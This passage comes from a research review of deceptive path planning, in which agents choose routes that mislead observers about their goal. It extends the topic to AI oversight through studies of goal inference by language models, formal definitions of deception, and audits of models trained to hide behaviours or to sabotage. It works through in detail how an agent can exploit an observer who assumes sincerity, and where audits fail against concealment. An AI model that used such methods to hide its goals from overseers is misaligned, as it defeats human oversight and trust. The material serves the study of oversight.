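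Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their score was that number if they got both goals right, half of it if they got one right, and its negative if they got neither right. Low scores mean the deception succeeded. But because the two plans share a goal, someone who completely fell for the decoy plan would still get a positive score.

Both deceptive policies lowered the average score compared with honest movement toward the true plan, especially before step 16. Exaggeration lowered it more than ambiguity did, as in Dragan and colleagues' experiment. Knowing about the deception made no consistent difference. Chen and colleagues had expected it to help and call this result inconclusive. They compare averages without reporting significance tests, so the small differences are weak evidence.

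### A preference for nearby goals

Chen and colleagues also expected people to read the two honest policies equally well, but scores were consistently higher for honest movement toward the true plan, whose goals were closer to the start. These goals were also on the right side of the screen, which might have made them easier to click, so Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with mirrored paths and 315 participants. They found the same pattern and conclude that people lean toward nearby goals.

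Chen and colleagues mention an alternative to this conclusion. The honest paths to the more distant goals come close to what Masters and Sardina call the last deceptive point, after which an agent can no longer hide its destination, while the paths to the nearer goals never do. The farther goals may therefore have been harder to identify for a while, even for an unbiased observer. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people's answers with the model's predictions for the same paths, and Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

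If people really do favor nearby goals when predicting where an agent is going, this conflicts with the observer model of Savas and colleagues. Its predictions depend only on changes in distance, so with equal priors, a nearby goal starts with the same probability as a distant one. An observer who favors nearby goals would initially consider them more likely.

The method can represent this through the prior Pr(G), which can change the best route. In the earlier six-state example, the feint had a cost of 1.28 and the direct route 1.40 at γ_a = 0.7. If the observer initially gives the true goal a probability of 2/3, the prediction for that goal at B rises from 0.212 to 0.350. This raises the feint's cost to 1.47, so the direct route is better. A nearby true goal is therefore harder to hide than the model with equal priors predicts, and a nearby decoy is more useful. To choose the right prior,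 a designer would need to know how strong the preference is.

Dragan and colleagues found other signs that people only partly resemble the assumed observer. In a test with a robot arm and 120 participants, some of those who were deceived reasoned as the model assumes, explaining that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it had been reaching for the other bottle. But people most often cited the direction of the movement and how close the arm was to a bottle.

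In their comparison of strategies, Dragan and colleagues also compared people's answers with the predictions of their own, similar observer model. Exaggerated and ambiguous paths deceived people more than the model predicted, and switching paths deceived them less. Many participants were sure that the disc on the ambiguous path was heading for one of the goals, when it was moving straight up the middle. The model correctly ranked exaggeration as the most deceptive strategy, but it was less accurate about how strongly people would hold their beliefs.

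A planner that relies on exact probabilities also needs those strengths. Neither Savas and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues estimated the efficiency parameter from their participants' answers, although one could estimate it from guesses collected at several points along a known path.

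## Observers that learn, intervene or expect deception, and the bearing on AI agents

The linear program finds the best deception against a fixed observer who does not expect deception. A real adversary might know how the agent plans, block its way or learn from its earlier trips.

### An observer who knows the policy

In the six-state example, suppose the observer knows which route the agent would take to each goal. At γ_a = 0.7, an agent heading for G1 takes the feint through B, and an agent heading for G2 also goes through B because it has no other route. When this observer sees the agent at B, its prediction therefore stays at 50/50, whereas the fixed observer would give the decoy a probability of 0.788. The feint still hides the goal until the agent reaches C, but it no longer misleads the observer toward the decoy. At γ_a = 0.9, an agent heading for G1 takes the direct route and only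 an agent heading for G2 goes through B, so the first move reveals the goal.

The feint at γ_a = 0.7 is also no longer worth its price. The exaggeration cost at B rises from 0.424 to 1, which brings the feint to 1.68, against 1.40 for the direct route. But the agent can do slightly better than always going directly. If it goes through B with probability q when heading for G1, and the observer knows q, the prediction for G1 at B is q/(1 + q) and the expected cost is

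1.40(1 − q) + q(0.98 + 1.40q/(1 + q))

This is lowest, at about 1.36, when q is about 0.20. A rare feint works because the observer, knowing that feints are rare, still gives the decoy a probability of 84 percent when the agent is at B. The agent can gain by acting randomly against this observer, but not against a fixed one. Linear programming no longer applies, as in Shi and colleagues' problem, because the cost of being at B depends on the policy.

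### A game between agent and observer

*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) also lets the observer act on its guesses. An attacker crosses a map to reach one of two goals. As it moves, a defender receives resources at a constant rate and permanently commits them to one goal or the other. The attacker tries to minimize the resources at its true goal, while the defender tries to maximize them. Both know the map and the prior probabilities of the goals.

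Rostobaya and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In equilibrium, the defender applies Bayes' rule to the attacker's actual strategy, including any deception, and does not assume that the attacker moves efficiently.

In equilibrium, the defender keeps track of the closest the attacker has come to the goal with the higher prior. On each move, it commits resources to that goal with a probability equal to the reduction in this closest distance divided by the length of the move. Otherwise it commits them to the less likely goal. An attacker heading for the more likely goal has to cover its whole starting distance to that goal on any route. Deception therefore gains it nothing, because it always faces the same expected amount of resources as if the defender had known its goal from the start.

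Only an attacker heading for the less likely goal benefits from the disguise. It takes the route that does best against this defender, which may begin by approaching the likelier goal. The disguise works only if attackers heading for the likelier goal sometimes use the same route, which they can do at no loss. They therefore choose at random between a shortest path and a longer one that stays on the shared route before turning off. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, they choose the longer path two-thirds of the time. Once those on the shortest path have turned off, an attacker still on the shared route is equally likely to be heading for either goal, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

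Rostobaya and colleagues compared this strategy with exaggerated and ambiguous routes computed from Dragan and colleagues' formulas, which optimize against a fixed observer. They tested 200 random 20×20 grids at each obstacle density, with up to 40 percent of the squares blocked. Against the equilibrium defender, both types of route did worse than the equilibrium strategy, and exaggeration did worse than ambiguity. Exaggeration's advantage in Dragan and colleagues' experiment with people may depend on observers not expecting it. However, the game also differs from that experiment in measuring misplaced resources instead of wrong guesses. The comparison did not include Savas and colleagues' linear program. The game also has only two goals, and its moves always succeed.

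Expecting deception helped the defender only slightly. On one 10×10 map, the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal, while a naive defender, who took the same attacker's movements at face value, placed 11. The naive defender placed only 8.33 units instead of 15 at the likelier goal but made up most of the loss at the other. On maps without obstacles, the two did equally well. The stronger argument for the equilibrium strategy is that it guarantees an average of at least 11.4 against any attacker, whereas an attacker who knew that the defender was naive could plan around that.

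### An observer who can block paths

Suttle and colleagues tested the 2022 method itself against an observer that can place an obstacle at one of several points. The observer picks the point where it expects an obstacle to lengthen the agent's trip the most. It forms its beliefs with the same maximum-entropy formula as before, so it does not expect deception.

Against such an observer, a false belief helps the agent only if it leads the observer to place the obstacle badly, and the deception costs of Savas and colleagues ignore obstacles. On one test map, their exaggeration policy took a shortest path at every value of γ_a shown, and their ambiguity policy did so at every value except 0.5. On another map, the observer could not obstruct some of the goals, but the exaggeration policy still made detours because of them, as did the ambiguity policy at γ_a = 0.5. These detours lengthened the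 trip without affecting where the observer put the obstacle.

Suttle and colleagues kept the linear program but proposed two replacements for the deception cost. The first is the greatest delay the observer believes it can cause. The second is the delay the agent would actually suffer from the obstacle the observer would choose. Both assign a fixed number to each state, so the program still finds a global optimum for the given costs. The extra computation is modest, since values must be computed once for each pair of goal and obstacle instead of once for each goal.

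They then let the observer intervene at different times, after which the agent took the shortest remaining route. The results depended on what they call the critical deception window, a period in which the observer's belief is sensitive to the agent's position and an obstacle makes the trip much longer. On the first map, the window covered steps 1 to 5. The new policies gave shorter trips than the old ones within the window, but the old ones did better outside it. On the other map, the window covered steps 19 to 30. The new policies beat exaggeration throughout the window, but the old ambiguity policy did better than them after step 26. Outside the window, the results were mixed.

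These averages pool ten values of γ_a, so they do not show how each method performs at its best setting. They still indicate that misleading an observer about the goal can be a poor substitute for influencing what the observer does.

### An observer who learns from earlier trips

Savas and colleagues briefly mention repeated encounters and suggest that the observer could build its prior from past data. This would change how likely the observer thinks each goal is, but not how it expects an agent to travel toward that goal. An observer that also learned the routes agents take could recognize a feint.

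Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such an observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*. Their observer is a neural network first trained to recognize goals from honest shortest paths. In each of 400 episodes with the deceptive agent, it sees between 40 and 60 percent of the route and assigns probabilities to five possible goals. Afterwards it receives the full route and the true goal and adjusts its parameters. The agent receives the observer's prediction. Cao and colleagues used grids of 49×49 and 100×100 squares and repeated each experiment 100 times.

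Two older deceptive planners based on reinforcement learning lost their effect. One, the Ambiguity Model, did well at first because the observer had seen only honest routes. But its route hardly changed, so the observer learned to recognize it. An agent that updated its policy after every episode also fell behind, because it was always adapting to the previous version of the observer.

Cao and colleagues' planner, Deceptive Meta Planning, makes the same update after every episode. Every two episodes, it also adjusts the starting point for those updates, aiming to do well against the observer after it has learned more. This planner kept the predicted probability of the true goal lowest throughout the 400 episodes, though its routes were slightly longer. In a further test, pursuers chased the agent toward whichever goal the observer rated most likely. They caught every type of agent more often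 as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for agents using Deceptive Meta Planning.

It is less clear why the planner works. The theoretical argument relies on a term for how the agent's route will change the observer's learning, but the implementation uses a gradient without second-order terms, and the agent sees only the observer's predictions, not its parameters. Some of the advantage may come from varying the route more. The description of the experiment is also inconsistent about whether the true goal changes between episodes or stays the same throughout a run. If it stays the same, the observer could learn the goal without looking at the route.

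Cao and colleagues cite the 2022 algorithm but did not test it. It would probably do poorly, because it computes the same policy every time it is given the same map, goals and settings.

### Does any of this apply to AI agents?

In their ethics statement, Savas and colleagues acknowledge that deceptive machines could damage public trust, and say they hope theoretical work like theirs will help others develop countermeasures. They do not discuss misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, so applying their result to such systems is an inference.

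In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues list maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the basis of the 2022 observer model, among existing methods for inferring an agent's goals. They also warn that a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever good behavior served those goals.

The weakness of inference that assumes sincerity carries over to AI agents. The observer estimates how likely a sincere agent with each goal would be to act this way. If the agent chooses its actions because of how they will look, Bayes' rule can make the observer confident in the wrong goal, and collecting more of the same evidence may not help. This weakness does not depend on grids or linear programs, and it applies equally when the observer is a language model.

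Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested language models in that role in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. The models saw between 10 and 100 percent of an agent's actions in four standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks, and named the most likely goal or goals from a list. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B included the right goal in 67 percent of cases with a tenth of the actions and in 97 percent with all of them. With a tenth of the actions, however, it named nearly five goals on average, which made it easier to include the right one. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, rose from 47 to 79 percent over the same range. The older GPT-4o scored 44 percent with a tenth of the actions and 45 percent with all of them, and did worse in between.

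None of the observed agents was trying to deceive, so these scores do not measure how well the models would recognize deception. The conventional program in the same comparison, which reached 99 percent with full evidence, scores each goal by how many of its necessary steps the agent has completed, so an agent that worked on a decoy goal first would presumably mislead it for a while.

Another limitation is that these observers need a list of candidate goals. Savas and colleagues' observer knows every possible destination, and Gusmão and colleagues supplied about 14 candidates per problem on average. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI agent. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty even without deception. It asked language models to infer what a person wanted beyond the goals the person had given a robot. At best, a Qwen model found 75 percent of the missing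 goals in one planning domain. But a model could identify most of the individual goals and still often fail to give a complete answer.

### Looking beyond behavior

An observer can also misjudge the goal of an agent that isn't trying to hide it. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal stated in its prompt. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves went toward the key. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key 67 percent of the time. An observer who saw only these moves might conclude that the key was the model's goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

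They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The probes identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid were efficient on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from a wrong map rather than a different goal. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because two of the four possible moves are often efficient. The observer in the 2022 method cannot distinguish a wrong map from a different goal, because the method assumes that the agent and observer share the same correct map.

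Overseers of AI systems can examine internal activity, which the drone's observer cannot do. But the probes recovered positions and planned moves, not a concealed purpose, and the model had no reason to hide anything. Altering the activity in a single layer did not change the model's behavior, so the probes may have found information that the model was not using at that point.

### What counts as deceiving an overseer

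Savas and colleagues tell their agent to deceive and give it a formula that measures how well it does so. An AI agent that hid its goals unprompted would have to get its motive from its training or its situation, and their theory does not predict when that would happen. The agent would also need a good model of its overseers. Even Cao and colleagues' adaptive planner received the observer's exact predictions after every episode.

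Judging such an agent requires a definition of deception that does not depend on the designer's formula. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose to measure it by its effect on the listener. A speaker is deceptive if the listener ends up worse off than if they had ignored the speaker and acted on their prior beliefs. The loss, which they call regret, can concern the listener's practical outcomes or the accuracy of their beliefs. (Their printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, so that a harmful message would have negative regret, but the text is clear that positive regret means deception.)

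Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in conversations about selling a house, nutrition advice and small talk. A combination of the two kinds of regret correlated with the ratings at 0.70, 0.37 and 0.48, while GPT-4's judgments correlated at 0.19 at most. The combined measure had an advantage because they fitted it by regression.

The definition is about communication, but it can also apply to the six-state example. Suppose the observer can guard one goal and scores 1 for choosing correctly. Using only the prior, it would score 0.5 on average. When the fixed observer sees the agent at B, it guards the decoy and scores 0, so the feint has a regret of 0.5. The informed observer at γ_a = 0.7 still assigns each goal a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.5 on average, so the same feint has no regret.

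This approach separates misleading an observer from withholding information, a distinction that the deception costs of Savas and colleagues do not make. The approach may be too lenient for AI oversight, however, because an agent that kept its overseers exactly as uncertain as before would count as neutral, even if it was hiding something they urgently needed to know.

### Auditing models that do not confess

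Unlike someone watching a drone, auditors of a language model can question it, rerun it with different inputs and inspect its internal activity. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much this helps. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to admit the behavior. An AI investigator then examined each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

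With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. It used another language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to steer the model toward honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

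The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's guesses, because the investigator used it too little, could not pick out the relevant parts or drew the wrong conclusion.

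An easier audit by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, was more successful. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, which ran the test, and flagged neither of two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much concealment alone reduces an auditor's chances of success.

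In both studies, the researchers also chose the hidden behavior, as Savas and colleagues chose their agent's goal. The models in AuditBench had learned not to confess, but they did not plan their behavior by predicting what the investigator would do. The audits therefore test whether overseers can find a concealed tendency, but not whether they could find one in an agent that anticipates how they will search.
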